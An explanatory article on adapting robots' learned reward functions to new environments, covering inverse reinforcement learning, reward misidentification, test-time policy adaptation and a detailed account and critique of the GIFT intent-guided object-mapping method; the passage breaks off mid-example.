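# Adapting a robot's learned reward to new environments by inferring what the person intended

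## What is a learned reward, and why does it fail in a new environment?

A reward function is a rule that scores what a robot does, and the robot tries to make that score as high as possible. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but for household work few people can put what they want into a formula. Researchers therefore often have the robot infer the rule from people, who demonstrate the task, choose between two runs of the robot, or push its arm when it goes wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from examples of the behaviour a person wants. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an early statement of the problem and characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. That set always has more than one member, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

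At test time, after learning, the robot works in scenes it did not train on. Their objects, layouts and circumstances differ from those in the demonstrations (a distribution shift), so a reward that worked well in training can give scores that have little to do with what the person wanted.

### Packing a bag for an art class

Suppose a person teaches a robot arm to pack a bag for an art class. This example comes from *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), which presents a method for reusing an old reward on new objects. A paintbrush and a dish scrubber lie on the table next to an open bag. The state at any moment is the position of the arm's joints and of every object. An action is one small movement of the arm or gripper. A trajectory, written ξ, is the alternating sequence of states and actions in one full run. The person guides the arm through a few trajectories, called demonstrations,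 that end with the paintbrush in the bag.

The reward scores a trajectory by its features, which are measurable properties such as the distance from the gripper to an object. In the linear form that Amin and colleagues use in their experiments,

R(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + …

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for the trajectory, and θ is a list of weights, one per feature. A large positive weight on "paintbrush in the bag" rewards the robot for packing the brush, while a negative weight on "cup close to the laptop" makes it take a longer path to keep the coffee away from the laptop.

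The person's intent is the general purpose behind the demonstrations, stated in words, such as "pack art supplies". The reward is a numerical proxy for that purpose, and the policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state to collect reward. An intent can have many numerical proxies, some of them poor, and the same reward can lead to quite different policies on two robots with different arms.

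A robot can also copy the person's actions directly without learning a reward, which is called behaviour cloning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare the two approaches on a drive across a city. A copied policy might contain "turn right at this junction", which is no help at junctions the expert never visited. An inferred reward might give high value to roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which the robot can apply on any street. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

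Copied policies pick up accidental patterns in the demonstrations. In a bookshelf test in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to pull out a book horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background colour. Against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, the upper book fell, and only 44% of attempts succeeded. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. Learning a reward through IRL is meant to avoid this kind of mistake, but whether it does depends on how the robot infers the reward's weights from the demonstrations.

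### Maximum entropy IRL

People demonstrate imperfectly, so a method that assumes optimal behaviour breaks at the first slip. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead treated demonstrations as samples from a distribution in which better trajectories are more likely:

p(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(θ)

R(ξ) is the score defined above. The exponential makes every term positive and turns differences in score into ratios of probability, so a trajectory that scores one point more than another is about 2.72 times as likely, and two with the same score are equally likely. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(R) over all the trajectories available to the robot, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula can also be written without Z, as p(ξ) proportional to exp(R(ξ)). It is exact when each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes depend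 on chance, the formula also has to multiply by their probabilities, and the version that is practical to compute is an approximation.

The exponential form follows from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over trajectories match the average feature values in the demonstrations. The principle is to choose the one with the highest entropy, because it requires no assumptions beyond those averages.

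Learning then means choosing the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Each weight is adjusted using its feature's average value in the demonstrations minus that feature's average value under the current model. If the person packs the brush in 80% of runs and the current weights predict 50%, the weight on the brush goes up. The weight stops changing when the two averages are equal.

Ziebart and colleagues tried this on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They learned the weights from a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. The predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route by expected travel time. The learned weights transferred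 to new trips, but this was an easy case because the same 22 counts still described every road. Transfer is harder when a robot that has only encountered brushes on a table finds a lump of modelling clay there.

### Ten demonstrations, two rewards

Two features describe the art bag. φ₁ is 1 if a paintbrush ends up in the bag, and φ₂ is 1 if any art supply does; otherwise each is 0. The robot can pack the brush, pack the scrubber or leave the bag empty. A slightly careless person gives ten demonstrations, packing the brush in eight, packing the scrubber in one and leaving the bag empty in one.

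The reward "pack the paintbrush" has weight ln 8 ≈ 2.08 on φ₁ and zero on φ₂, while "pack art supplies" has zero on φ₁ and ln 8 on φ₂. Since exp(ln 8) is 8 and exp(0) is 1, Z in the training scene is 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 under either reward. The new scene has clay in place of the paintbrush.

| Scene | Robot packs | (φ₁, φ₂) | "Pack the paintbrush": score, probability | "Pack art supplies": score, probability |
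|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | paintbrush | (1, 1) | 2.08, 80% | 2.08, 80% |
| Training | scrubber | (0, 0) | 0, 10% | 0, 10% |
| Training | nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 10% | 0, 10% |
| New | clay | (0, 1) | 0, 33% | 2.08, 80% |
| New | scrubber | (0, 0) | 0, 33% | 0, 10% |
| New | nothing | (0, 0) | 0, 33% | 0, 10% |

Both rewards reproduce the demonstrated frequencies exactly in training, so no reward can fit the demonstrations better. They differ on the clay, which is well worth packing under one reward but worth no more than the scrubber under the other.

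Any other way of splitting the 2.08 points between the two weights fits just as well. Because φ₁ and φ₂ are equal in every training trajectory, a learner that starts with both weights at zero will raise them by equal amounts and end with 1.04 on each. The clay then gets 59% because of where the weights started, not because of anything about the person. A hundred more demonstrations in the same scene would not break the tie between the possible splits, but a single one with a sketchbook would.

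The maximum entropy method removes some of the ambiguity. Ziebart and colleagues point out that weights of zero make any demonstration optimal, since every trajectory then scores the same. Under their model, zero weights give each of the three options a probability of one third, which makes these ten demonstrations about a hundred times less likely than they are under either reward in the table. But the method cannot choose between features that always change together.

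### A wrong reward, or a right one on strange inputs

Amin and colleagues distinguish two failures under distribution shift. In one, which they call reward misspecification, the demonstrations cover only some situations, and the robot learns a reward that fits them but misses the person's purpose. In their example, a person keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop, meaning "avoid liquids near water-sensitive objects", but the robot learns "avoid laptops". A robot that learns "pack the paintbrush" makes the same mistake.

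In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured how severe this problem can be. They learned rewards from choices between pairs of trajectories, using the same exponential formula as above but with only two options in the sum. In one task, a simulated robot feeds a person with a spoon. Nearly all the training runs approached the mouth from the front, and the learned reward came to depend on the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. The difference is 10 when the spoon is ten centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth, and −20 when the spoon is twenty centimetres past it, behind the head. A reward that favours lower numbers therefore ranks the position behind the head highest.

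The learned reward picked the better trajectory in 97.6% of held-out pairs, but a robot that optimised it succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, against 99.0% for one that optimised the true reward. In an itch-scratching task, the learned reward was 92.8% accurate on held-out pairs, but the robot succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, against 97.0% with the true reward. A shortage of data or wrong labels can't explain these failures, since the training set held 52,326 pairs and the labels came directly from the true reward. Poor optimisation doesn't explain them either, because in the feeding task the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher average score (277) than the good one (124).

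Nobody had changed the environment in these tests. The robot reached unfamiliar situations by itself because the learned reward gave its highest scores to situations that never occurred in the training runs. So high accuracy on held-out examples from the same source is weak evidence that a reward is sound, even if the environment stays the same. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) deliberately creates a related confusion in simulated scenes of two cubes that differ in both size and colour, when only size matters.

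The other failure is what Amin and colleagues call out-of-distribution misgeneralisation. The robot has recovered the right preference for the training scenes, but the reward gives arbitrary values to inputs unlike those in training. Suppose the weights are those of "pack art supplies", and a neural network trained on pictures of brushes and scrubbers computes φ₂. Its training does not determine its output for clay. If it outputs 0.3 for the clay and 0.7 for a toothbrush, the scores are 0.62 and 1.46, and the robot is more than twice as likely to pack the toothbrush as the clay. No positive weight on φ₂ would reverse that order, because the error is in the feature.

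The two failures look the same to an observer, because the clay stays on the table in both. They are also less distinct than their definitions imply. Both rewards listed in the table fit the ten training demonstrations, so calling one of them misspecified requires outside knowledge of what the person meant. Methods that infer intent usually take this from a language model's general knowledge of why people do things.

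A robot can also fail when its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites it as a case where trained agents can confuse running right with getting the coin. Tien and colleagues distinguish this problem, called goal misgeneralisation, from the one they study, because the true reward was present throughout training and the fault is in the policy, so repairing the reward would not help.

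### Where adaptation can act

The formula R(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) has few parts, and a method can intervene at each of them.

A method can change how the robot interprets the scene and leave the reward unchanged. GIFT does this by using a language model to treat the clay as a paintbrush before the old reward scores anything. In the example above, the clay's features change from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so it scores 2.08 even under "pack the paintbrush". A good interpretation can therefore make up for a reward that was too narrow, but a bad one does as much harm, since a toothbrush interpreted as a paintbrush would also score 2.08.

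Other methods change which features count. If the robot's list contains only "paintbrush in the bag", no choice of weights makes clay worth packing, so someone or something has to add a feature. If the list already has the right features, changing the weights is enough, and a person can supply the evidence by correcting the robot. Pushing the robot's arm is an imprecise way to do this, though. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that one push changes many features at once, and they also let people move an object while the robot's motion stays the same. The most drastic option is to discard the old reward and have a large pretrained model supply a new one for each scene. This removes the old reward's mistakes, but it also loses what the demonstrations taught unless the model sees them too.

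### Updating the policy instead

A separate line of work keeps the source of reward fixed and changes the policy while the robot is running. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call their version TT-VLA. It starts from a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. A second pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen, watches the images and estimates progress p on the instruction, from 0 to 1. The reward for each step is the change in that estimate:

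r_t = p_t − p_{t−1}

Every few steps (eight worked best), the system adjusts the policy's weights to make movements that raised the estimate more likely and movements that lowered it less likely. A clipping rule keeps each adjustment small. Each new episode starts from the original policy.

Reinforcement learning normally also looks ahead, judging an action by the reward it leads to later. Liu and colleagues drop this. One reason is that a single episode is too little data for learning to predict future reward. They also show that the obvious prediction, the progress still to be made, is useless here. With no discounting, the learning signal is the reward plus the progress remaining after the step minus the progress remaining before it:

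(p_t − p_{t−1}) + (1 − p_t) − (1 − p_{t−1}) = 0

Everything cancels and the policy learns nothing, so TT-VLA uses only the immediate change in estimated progress as the reward. In a real-robot trial of "put banana on plate", the gripper picked up the banana and then drifted away from the plate. The progress estimate fell, the reward turned negative, and the updated policy brought the banana back and put it on the plate.

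TT-VLA's gains are consistent and mostly small. In simulation, with the widely used model OpenVLA, average success rose from 36.4% to 39.8% when positions changed, from 39.8% to 41.9% when appearances changed, and from 38.6% to 41.5% when objects, containers or wording changed. In the condition closest to the art bag, a single unfamiliar object, success rose from 45.0% to 46.25%, which is three more successes in 240 trials (80 on each of three random seeds). On a physical arm, TT-VLA also improved on OpenVLA in nine tasks, with ten trials of each.

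*VANE* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests each candidate update against later observations before keeping it, but still finds that the benefit depends on the task and the robot. *VLRLA* (2026) keeps the model's parameters fixed and gives the model a running record of past attempts and their rewards.

If the progress estimator counts putting a toothbrush in the art bag as progress, TT-VLA will make the robot better at packing toothbrushes. Liu and colleagues warn that imperfect reward signals may pull behaviour away from the intended task, and they recommend human oversight and limits on the robot's actions. Updating the policy helps when the robot fumbles the right object, but when it reaches for the wrong one, either the score or the scene description that goes into it has to change.

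## How can an old reward be reused on objects the robot has never seen?

The hard part is knowing when to treat clay as a paintbrush. The two don't look alike and their names have no words in common, so GIFT relies on a language model's knowledge of what people use them for. An earlier household robot used such knowledge to write tidying rules, without a reward function, and its successes and failures explain much of GIFT's design.

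### Turning a few examples into a rule

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) built a robot that tidies a room according to one person's habits. The person types a few example placements, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple shirts and black shirts in the closet. The system writes these as lines of Python code, one per object, followed by an unfinished comment that begins with "Summary". A language model completes the comment with the rule that light-coloured clothes go in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes go in the closet. A second prompt gives the model this summary, the names of some new objects and the possible places, and the model fills in where each object goes. It puts black socks in the closet and a beige shirt in the drawer, although the person mentioned neither.

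The model places objects much more accurately when it writes the summary first. When Wu and colleagues gave it the same four examples and asked for placements directly, it put the new socks in the drawer and the new shirts in the closet, which is reasonable but not how this person sorts clothes. Across 96 written scenarios, the model placed 91.2% of unseen objects correctly with a summary and 78.5% without one. With no examples, only common sense, it placed 45.6% correctly. Summaries written by a human raised the figure to 97.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from bad summaries rather than from applying good ones.

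The most common bad summary only listed the objects in the examples. The robot can't use a rule about yellow shirts and white socks to place a beige shirt. Older language models made this mistake more often. One of them, text-davinci-002, placed 84.1% of the example objects correctly but only 75.7% of the unseen ones, while its successor scored almost the same on both.

A good summary also makes it easier for the robot to recognise objects. TidyBot uses CLIP, a network that scores how well an image fits a piece of text, and takes the candidate labels from the nouns in the summary. On 222 close-up photographs, CLIP chose the right label 95.5% of the time from those few categories, 70.7% when the labels were the names of the individual objects in the scenario, and 52.3% when they were the names of all the objects in the tests. The physical robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly. The largest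 single source of error was its overhead camera, which missed 7.5% of the objects.

Each of those written scenarios follows a clear rule, but real households are less orderly. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected 432 arrangements from 72 people, who stocked pantries, fridges, dressers and shelves in an online task. A version of TidyBot running on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one Wu and colleagues used, matched a person's own placements only 44% of the time. The best method reached 59%. It lists several acceptable places for an object where the person's habits vary, and it considers what is already on the shelves. The TidyBot version summarises one past arrangement, picked at random. Ramachandruni and Chernova argue that such a summary fits that arrangement too closely, while a single description of many arrangements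 tends to become too general. Their measure is strict, because it counts only the shelf in the target arrangement as correct, even though someone may be happy with the peanut butter on either of two shelves.

TidyBot's rules are also limited to specifying where an object goes and, through a second summary, whether to place or toss it. They don't specify how far to keep a cup from a laptop on the way, or how long a detour is worth taking to keep that distance. A learned reward stores these trade-offs as numbers. GIFT keeps those numbers and uses language only to determine what the new objects should be treated as.

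### Similarity that depends on the purpose

The obvious way to match a new object with an old one is by a fixed measure of similarity. A network trained on images might put a dish scrubber closest to a paintbrush because they look alike, while one trained on text might put it closest to a toothbrush because the names are similar. Wu and colleagues tried matching by name in their tidying scenarios, placing each new object where the example with the most similar name had gone. This was right for 77.8% or 83.7% of unseen objects, depending on the network, well above the result for common sense alone but below that for the summaries.

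Better networks would probably narrow that gap but not close it, because a measure that gives two objects the same score for everyone will be wrong for some people. For example, a person who sorts by garment would put a white shirt with a black shirt, while a person who sorts by colour would put it with white socks.

One remedy is to ask people what they consider similar. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed people three robot trajectories at a time and asked which two were most alike. They trained a representation of robot behaviour on the answers, then used it to learn rewards for different people and tasks. This bases similarity on human judgement, but it needs many answers, and the same representation has to serve every task.

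Amin and colleagues instead let similarity change with the intent. They write the similarity between a training state s and a test state s′ as

K(s, s′ | ω), a number from 0 to 1

where ω is the intent in words and the vertical bar means "given". A value of 1 means that the two states are equivalent for that purpose. Under "pack art supplies", a state with a paintbrush is equivalent to one with clay or a sketchbook. Under "set aside painting supplies", the paintbrush belongs with watercolours and an easel, and the clay and the sketchbook are irrelevant. The objects are the same in both cases, so the robot needs an estimate of ω before it can compare anything.

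### Step 1: inferring the intent from a contrast

A demonstration taken alone doesn't show which parts of it matter. If an arm carries a cup in a curve, the curve may be there to avoid a laptop, or it may be the only way the arm can move. GIFT therefore pairs the demonstrations with reference trajectories, which show ordinary robot behaviour in the same scenes, such as the shortest path to the goal. If the shortest path runs over the laptop and the person's path goes round it, the detour needs an explanation. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, had already used a language model to explain differences of this kind when searching for missing reward features. In GIFT, the step is

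ω̂ = J(D_H, D_¬H)

D_H is the set of human demonstrations, D_¬H is the set of reference trajectories, and J is a call to a language model. ω̂ is an estimate of the person's true intent, which the robot never observes.

In Amin and colleagues' overview, the robot packs paintbrushes in the demonstrations and snacks in the reference trajectories. The model's ranked guesses are that the person prefers to pack art supplies, to move objects, or to pack flat items. "Move objects" is a poor explanation because the robot moves objects in both sets. If the robot had packed clay instead of snacks in the reference trajectories, "pack art supplies" would fail for the same reason, and "pack painting supplies" would be the better guess. Comparing the demonstrations with a shortest-path reference that carries the same paintbrush to the same bag would reveal something about the person's preferred route but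 very little about why the brush was worth packing.

The language model receives text, not video. The text lists the value of each feature at each time step and describes what the feature measures. An example in the prompt, from an imaginary task with a banana and a scalpel, uses closeness, which is 1 when two objects are near each other and 0 when they are far apart or one is missing. The banana's closeness to the scalpel rises from 0.11 to 0.85 in the default trajectory and falls from 0.45 to 0.14 in the person's trajectory. The example's sample answer is that the person prefers to keep edible objects at a safe distance from sharp tools.

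From the numbers in that example, we can infer only that the person wants the two objects apart. The inference about food and sharp tools comes from the words "banana" and "scalpel". If the objects were labeled "object A" and "object B", the same traces would not support that inference, so GIFT needs correct names for objects before it starts.

### The three language-model calls

Amin and colleagues carry out the method with three calls to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024.

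In the first call, the model infers the intent and returns three possible motivations, with the most likely first. Each is a sentence or two about what the person prefers, together with the features that support it. The instructions rule out descriptions of the movement itself, such as minimising distance, and vague answers such as "the human prefers to avoid objects". They also require categories instead of particular objects, such as "sharp objects near fruit" rather than "scalpels near peaches". The model also gets a list of guiding questions, including what the objects in the person's demonstrations have in common.

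These instructions help prevent the failure in TidyBot, where the summary merely listed the examples, but they don't settle how general the inferred intent should be. The prompt requires answers that are categories and also as specific as possible. "Art supplies" and "painting supplies" are both categories, and demonstrations with only paintbrushes fit either one. The model has to choose between them, and its choice determines whether clay goes in the bag.

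The second call turns the motivations into a test for objects. The model extracts the object names from the supporting features, groups them by what they have in common and labels each group with a short question, usually a yes-or-no one. The prompt's example is "is this a fruit?", and a suitable question for the art bag would be "is this an art supply?" Each object may belong to only one group, and the prompt discourages labels as broad as "is this an object?"

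In the third call, the model receives the names of the training objects, the names of the new objects, the motivations and the questions. It returns a dictionary that assigns every new object either to one training object or to the word "distractor". Several new objects may map to the same training object. If there is no strong match, the instruction is to choose "distractor". For a table with clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber, the intended result is

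clay → paintbrush, toothbrush → distractor, dish scrubber → distractor

The formulas use a single intent ω̂, but the prompt in the third call includes the whole set of motivations, which could affect results. If the first guess is "pack art supplies" and the second is "pack painting supplies", the model gets support for both packing the clay and leaving it out, and has to weigh the two itself.

### Steps 2 and 3: measuring similarity and mapping the scene

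With ω̂ in hand, the mapping from a test state to a training state is

f(s′) = the training state s with the highest K(s, s′ | ω̂)

Taken literally, this would replace the whole test state, including the arm's position, with a training state, even if no training state were similar. The implementation instead changes only the identities of objects and keeps continuous values such as the robot's pose. For example, clay 30 centimetres from the bag becomes a paintbrush 30 centimetres from the bag. It labels objects that have no match "distractor".

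GIFT maps a trajectory by applying f to each state separately. One set of assignments should still work for a whole scene, because the third prompt contains names but no positions, and the names don't change as the arm moves.

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Amin and colleagues computed the intent, then ran the mapping ten times and kept the most frequent result. If seven runs mapped the clay to a paintbrush and three to a distractor, it would count as a paintbrush. The vote reduces the effect of an unlucky sample but can't correct a mistaken intent, since all ten runs use the same one.

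K can take any value from 0 to 1, but the implementation uses only 1 for a relevant object, which gets a match, and 0 for a distractor. Amin and colleagues point out that the model could rate relevance on a continuous scale instead. The effect would be limited, because K does not appear in the final score. If clay matched the paintbrush with a similarity of 0.6 and watercolours matched it with 0.9, the mapping would turn both into paintbrushes, and both would receive a paintbrush's full score.

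Degrees of equivalence would still help in choosing between training objects. If clay is equivalent to both a paintbrush and a sketchbook, a yes-or-no measure produces a tie, and the language model breaks it in some unstated way. The choice matters whenever the old reward weights brushes and sketchbooks differently. A continuous scale would also let an engineer set the cut-off for distractors. It also suits the error bound that Amin and colleagues derive, which grows as the matches get worse.

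### Step 4: scoring with the unchanged reward

The robot scores a new trajectory ξ′ by mapping it first and then applying the old reward:

R̃(ξ′ | ω̂) = R(f(ξ′))

The robot uses the reward R̃ at test time. The weights θ inside R and the program that computes the features φ stay as they were after training. The robot still plans with the real clay, in its real position, and chooses the trajectory whose mapped version scores highest. Because GIFT never alters R, it works in principle with any method of learning the reward, including one that trains a neural network. In experiments using maximum entropy IRL, GIFT predicted people's preferences better than mappings based on appearance, names or common sense without an intent.

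### One scene scored under two intents

Suppose the robot has learned a reward from demonstrations in which a person packs a paintbrush. It depends on two features, and all the numbers here are illustrative. φ₁ is the closeness of the paintbrush to the bag, which is 1 minus the distance in metres, or 0 if there is no paintbrush. φ₂ is the height of the gripper above the table in metres, because the person carried things low. Both are sums over three moments: the start, the middle and the end of the run. The learned reward is

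R = 2φ₁ − φ₂

At test time the table holds clay and a set of watercolours, each 0.6 metres from the bag, and a toothbrush. In one candidate trajectory the robot packs the clay. The clay's distance from the bag is 0.6, 0.3 and then 0, so its closeness is 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, a total of 2.1. The gripper's height is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, a total of 0.4. In the other trajectory the robot packs the watercolours. Their closeness takes the same values, but the robot has to lift them over a jar, so the heights are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 0.6. For comparison, if the robot keeps still, the heights total 0.3.

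The scene has no paintbrush, so without a mapping φ₁ is 0 whatever the robot does. The scores are −0.4 for packing the clay, −0.6 for packing the watercolours and −0.3 for keeping still. The robot keeps still because it loses points for lifting and gains none for packing.

Under "pack art supplies", GIFT treats both the clay and the watercolours as paintbrushes, and the toothbrush as a distractor. The reward takes only one paintbrush, and GIFT's formulas don't specify how to combine two, so this example uses whichever is closer to the bag at each moment. Packing the clay ranks first with a score of 2 × 2.1 − 0.4 = 3.8, ahead of packing the watercolours, which scores 2 × 2.1 − 0.6 = 3.6.

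Under "set aside painting supplies", only the watercolours are treated as a paintbrush. When the robot packs the clay, the watercolours stay where they are, with a closeness of 0.4 at each of the three moments, or 1.2 in total. The score for packing the clay falls to 2 × 1.2 − 0.4 = 2.0, while packing the watercolours still scores 3.6, which reverses the ranking.

| How the robot interprets the scene | Pack the clay | Pack the watercolours | Keep still |
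|---|---|---|---|
| No mapping | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| "Pack art supplies" | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| "Set aside painting supplies" | 2.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 |

The maximum entropy formula converts these gaps into probabilities. If the two packing trajectories are the only options, the robot picks the clay 55% of the time under the first intent and 17% under the second. The motion and the reward are the same in both rows.

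Under the first intent, the mapping makes the two objects equally worth packing, so the robot chooses between them using its old preference for low movements. TidyBot's rule would send both objects to the bag without accounting for the lift. Under the second intent, packing the clay scores slightly less than keeping still, because the robot gains nothing from the clay and loses a little reward for lifting it. At least in this example, there is no separate penalty for touching a distractor.

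Amin and colleagues show similar switches in two of their own scenes. When the intent is to pack reading material, the robot packs a notebook instead of an art supply. When the intent is to store electronics, it puts away a headset and treats a valuable bracelet as a distractor. The bracelet would belong in the drawer if the intent were to store valuables.

### How readily does a language model leave an object out?

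GIFT depends on the third call to label objects "distractor" often enough. If the model matches objects too readily, toothbrushes end up in the art bag. Research on tidying suggests this could be a problem. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) added an explicit option to leave an object unplaced and tested it in simulated rooms with several pieces of furniture. Their language-model baseline, Ramachandruni and Chernova's method running on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, left out only 22% of the objects that should have stayed unplaced. A small model trained on a single user's past arrangements left out 56%.

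The small model found the right place for only 17% of the objects that did belong in the room, compared with 30% for the language model. Collin and Ayub's combined system, APOLLO, starts with the small model and passes an object to the language model only when the small model's two best options are nearly tied. APOLLO left out 47% of the irrelevant objects and correctly placed 25% of the others. On the arrangements that Ramachandruni and Chernova collected from real people, where every object must be placed, APOLLO reached 61%, the small model alone 59%, and the TidyBot version 44%.

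These results apply only partly to GIFT. A language model generated the simulated rooms and the users' habits, so the 22% doesn't measure agreement with real people. GIFT's third call is also easier, because the language model applies a yes-or-no question, with an instruction to reject weak matches, instead of choosing among dozens of shelves. The small model couldn't replace the language model in GIFT, because it learns a separate list of numbers for each object in a fixed vocabulary and has almost no information about an object that never appeared in the user's past arrangements.

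### What comes along with the borrowed identity

Once clay stands in for a paintbrush, the old reward treats it as one in every respect. This is harmless when the reward depends only on the distance to the bag. But if the person always carried brushes with the bristles up and the reward has a weight for that, the robot will try to keep some arbitrary end of the clay pointing up. The language model judges whether two objects play the same role in the intent, but it doesn't judge each feature separately.

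The same thing happens when the stakes differ. Suppose the intent is to keep liquids away from water-sensitive objects, the training scenes had a half-full coffee cup and a laptop, and the new scene has a brimming bowl of soup and a tablet. Mapping the bowl to the cup and the tablet to the laptop gives the robot a sensible reason to take a detour. But the penalty for a given distance is still the one it learned for the cup, and a person would probably keep the soup further away. A continuous K would not correct this, because it measures how well the objects match, not how much worse a spill would be.

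Substitution also leaves objects where they are, so a paintbrush may lie in a corner of the table where no training object ever lay. This usually causes little trouble for a linear reward based on distance, which gives a closer brush a higher score anywhere on the table. A neural network that learned its reward from a few positions might not do the same. It would receive a familiar object in an unfamiliar place, and GIFT has no step that moves the object to a familiar one.

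## How well does reuse guided by intent work in robot tests?

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tabletop tasks with a simulated Jaco arm, then recreated two of them on a real Franka arm. They chose the true intent of every task themselves. In simulation, they wrote a reward to express that intent and used it to generate the "human-preferred" trajectories, so a method does well there if it matches that reward on objects missing from the demonstrations.

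In Place Mug, the person wants the robot to avoid carrying liquids near water-sensitive objects. In Sweep Spill, the robot has to sweep paper items away from a spill. Pack Backpack has two possible intents, packing art supplies or packing reading material, and Store Into Drawer also has two, putting away valuables or putting away electronics. The tasks use more than 50 objects, with separate training and test sets for each task. The paper's abstract describes all of them as unseen, but its description of the tasks gives the same figure for training and test objects combined.

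### The competing methods

All the methods map each new scene onto training objects and score the result with the same learned reward. They differ only in how they match the objects.

One competing method matches objects by appearance, using DINO, an image network from 2021 that turns a picture into a list of numbers. Amin and colleagues had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, make three pictures of each object, then averaged the three lists to reduce the effect of chance differences in lighting or shape. A second method does the same with written descriptions of the objects and BERT, a text network from 2018. Both compare objects by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

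These two competing methods treat a new object as a distractor if its similarity falls below a cut-off. The fixed version uses the average similarity among the training states as the cut-off. The "oracle" version uses whichever value gives the best results on the test objects. Finding that value requires the correct answers, so a deployed robot could not use the oracle version, but it shows the most that tuning could achieve.

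The last baseline is GPT-4o, the model GIFT uses, but without the inferred intent. It gets the names of the training objects and the new objects, and an instruction to use common sense.

### Checking the inferred intents

Before the main tests, Amin and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o infers sensible intents. They gave it three pairs of demonstrations and reference trajectories, repeated the inference ten times per task, and measured the cosine similarity between the inferred and true intents. For every intent and both arms, the inferred intent was closer to the true one than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects" was.

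This check is easy to pass. "Pack painting supplies" would probably pass too, because its wording is so close to "pack art supplies", but a robot following it would still leave the clay on the table. A harder check would have used near misses like this as the control, or asked people whether the inferred sentence was what they meant. It is also unclear why Amin and colleagues label the second intent "Keep Distance to Electronics" in the chart for this check, since the task is about sweeping paper away from a spill.

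### Win rates

The main measure is the pairwise win rate. Each method scores two test trajectories and picks the one with the higher score. It earns one point if the simulated person prefers that trajectory and half a point for a tie, so random guessing averages 0.5. The tests randomly varied the start and goal positions, object types and object placements, and used 250 pairs per scene and three random seeds.

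GIFT had the highest win rate on all four tasks. Amin and colleagues report a lead over the next best method of 20% on Pack Backpack and Store Into Drawer, which they consider the harder tasks, and 7% on Place Mug and Sweep Spill. They show the win rates as bars without printed values and don't specify whether the leads are percentage points or relative gains. If the next best method scored 0.70, a 20% lead would put GIFT at 0.90 if measured in percentage points and 0.84 if relative.

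The effective sample is also smaller than 250 pairs. If the pairs were independent, a win rate of 0.80 would have a standard error of about 0.025, and three seeds would shrink it further. But the mapping depends on object names, not positions. Once GPT-4o has matched the clay to the paintbrush, it will usually do so again in every other pair that contains clay, so hundreds of pairs mostly repeat a few dozen judgements about objects. The error bars indicate how much the results would change with new layouts of the same objects. With new objects, the 7% leads could plausibly shrink a lot or disappear. The 20% leads are harder to attribute to a lucky choice of objects, though that choice matters there in another way.

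### Objects that fool the rivals

To find out where the win rates come from, Amin and colleagues looked at the matches themselves. A false positive is an irrelevant object that a method matches to a training object, such as a toothbrush mapped to a paintbrush. A false negative is a relevant object that it labels a distractor, such as clay left on the table. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

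TP is the number of relevant objects that the method accepts, FP the number of false positives and FN the number of false negatives. F1 is 1 when there are no errors. The formula doesn't include correctly rejected objects, so correctly rejecting a stapler doesn't directly raise a method's score.

GIFT had the highest F1 on every task (again, the charts have no printed values). For Pack Backpack and Store Into Drawer, Amin and colleagues also tested three kinds of objects that they expected to cause confusion:

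- objects with similar names, such as a toothbrush and a paintbrush
- objects that look alike, such as a broomstick and a paintbrush
- objects that people could group in more than one way. A metal paintbrush, a wooden pencil and a screwdriver could be two art supplies and a tool, or two metal objects and a wooden one.

GIFT made fewer errors of both types on these objects than the competing methods based on appearance and names. The oracle versions of those methods sometimes handled one kind of confusion but did badly on another.

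Tuning the cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the intent is to pack art supplies, and a network gives these invented similarities to a paintbrush: toothbrush 0.8, watercolours 0.7, broomstick 0.6 and clay 0.5.

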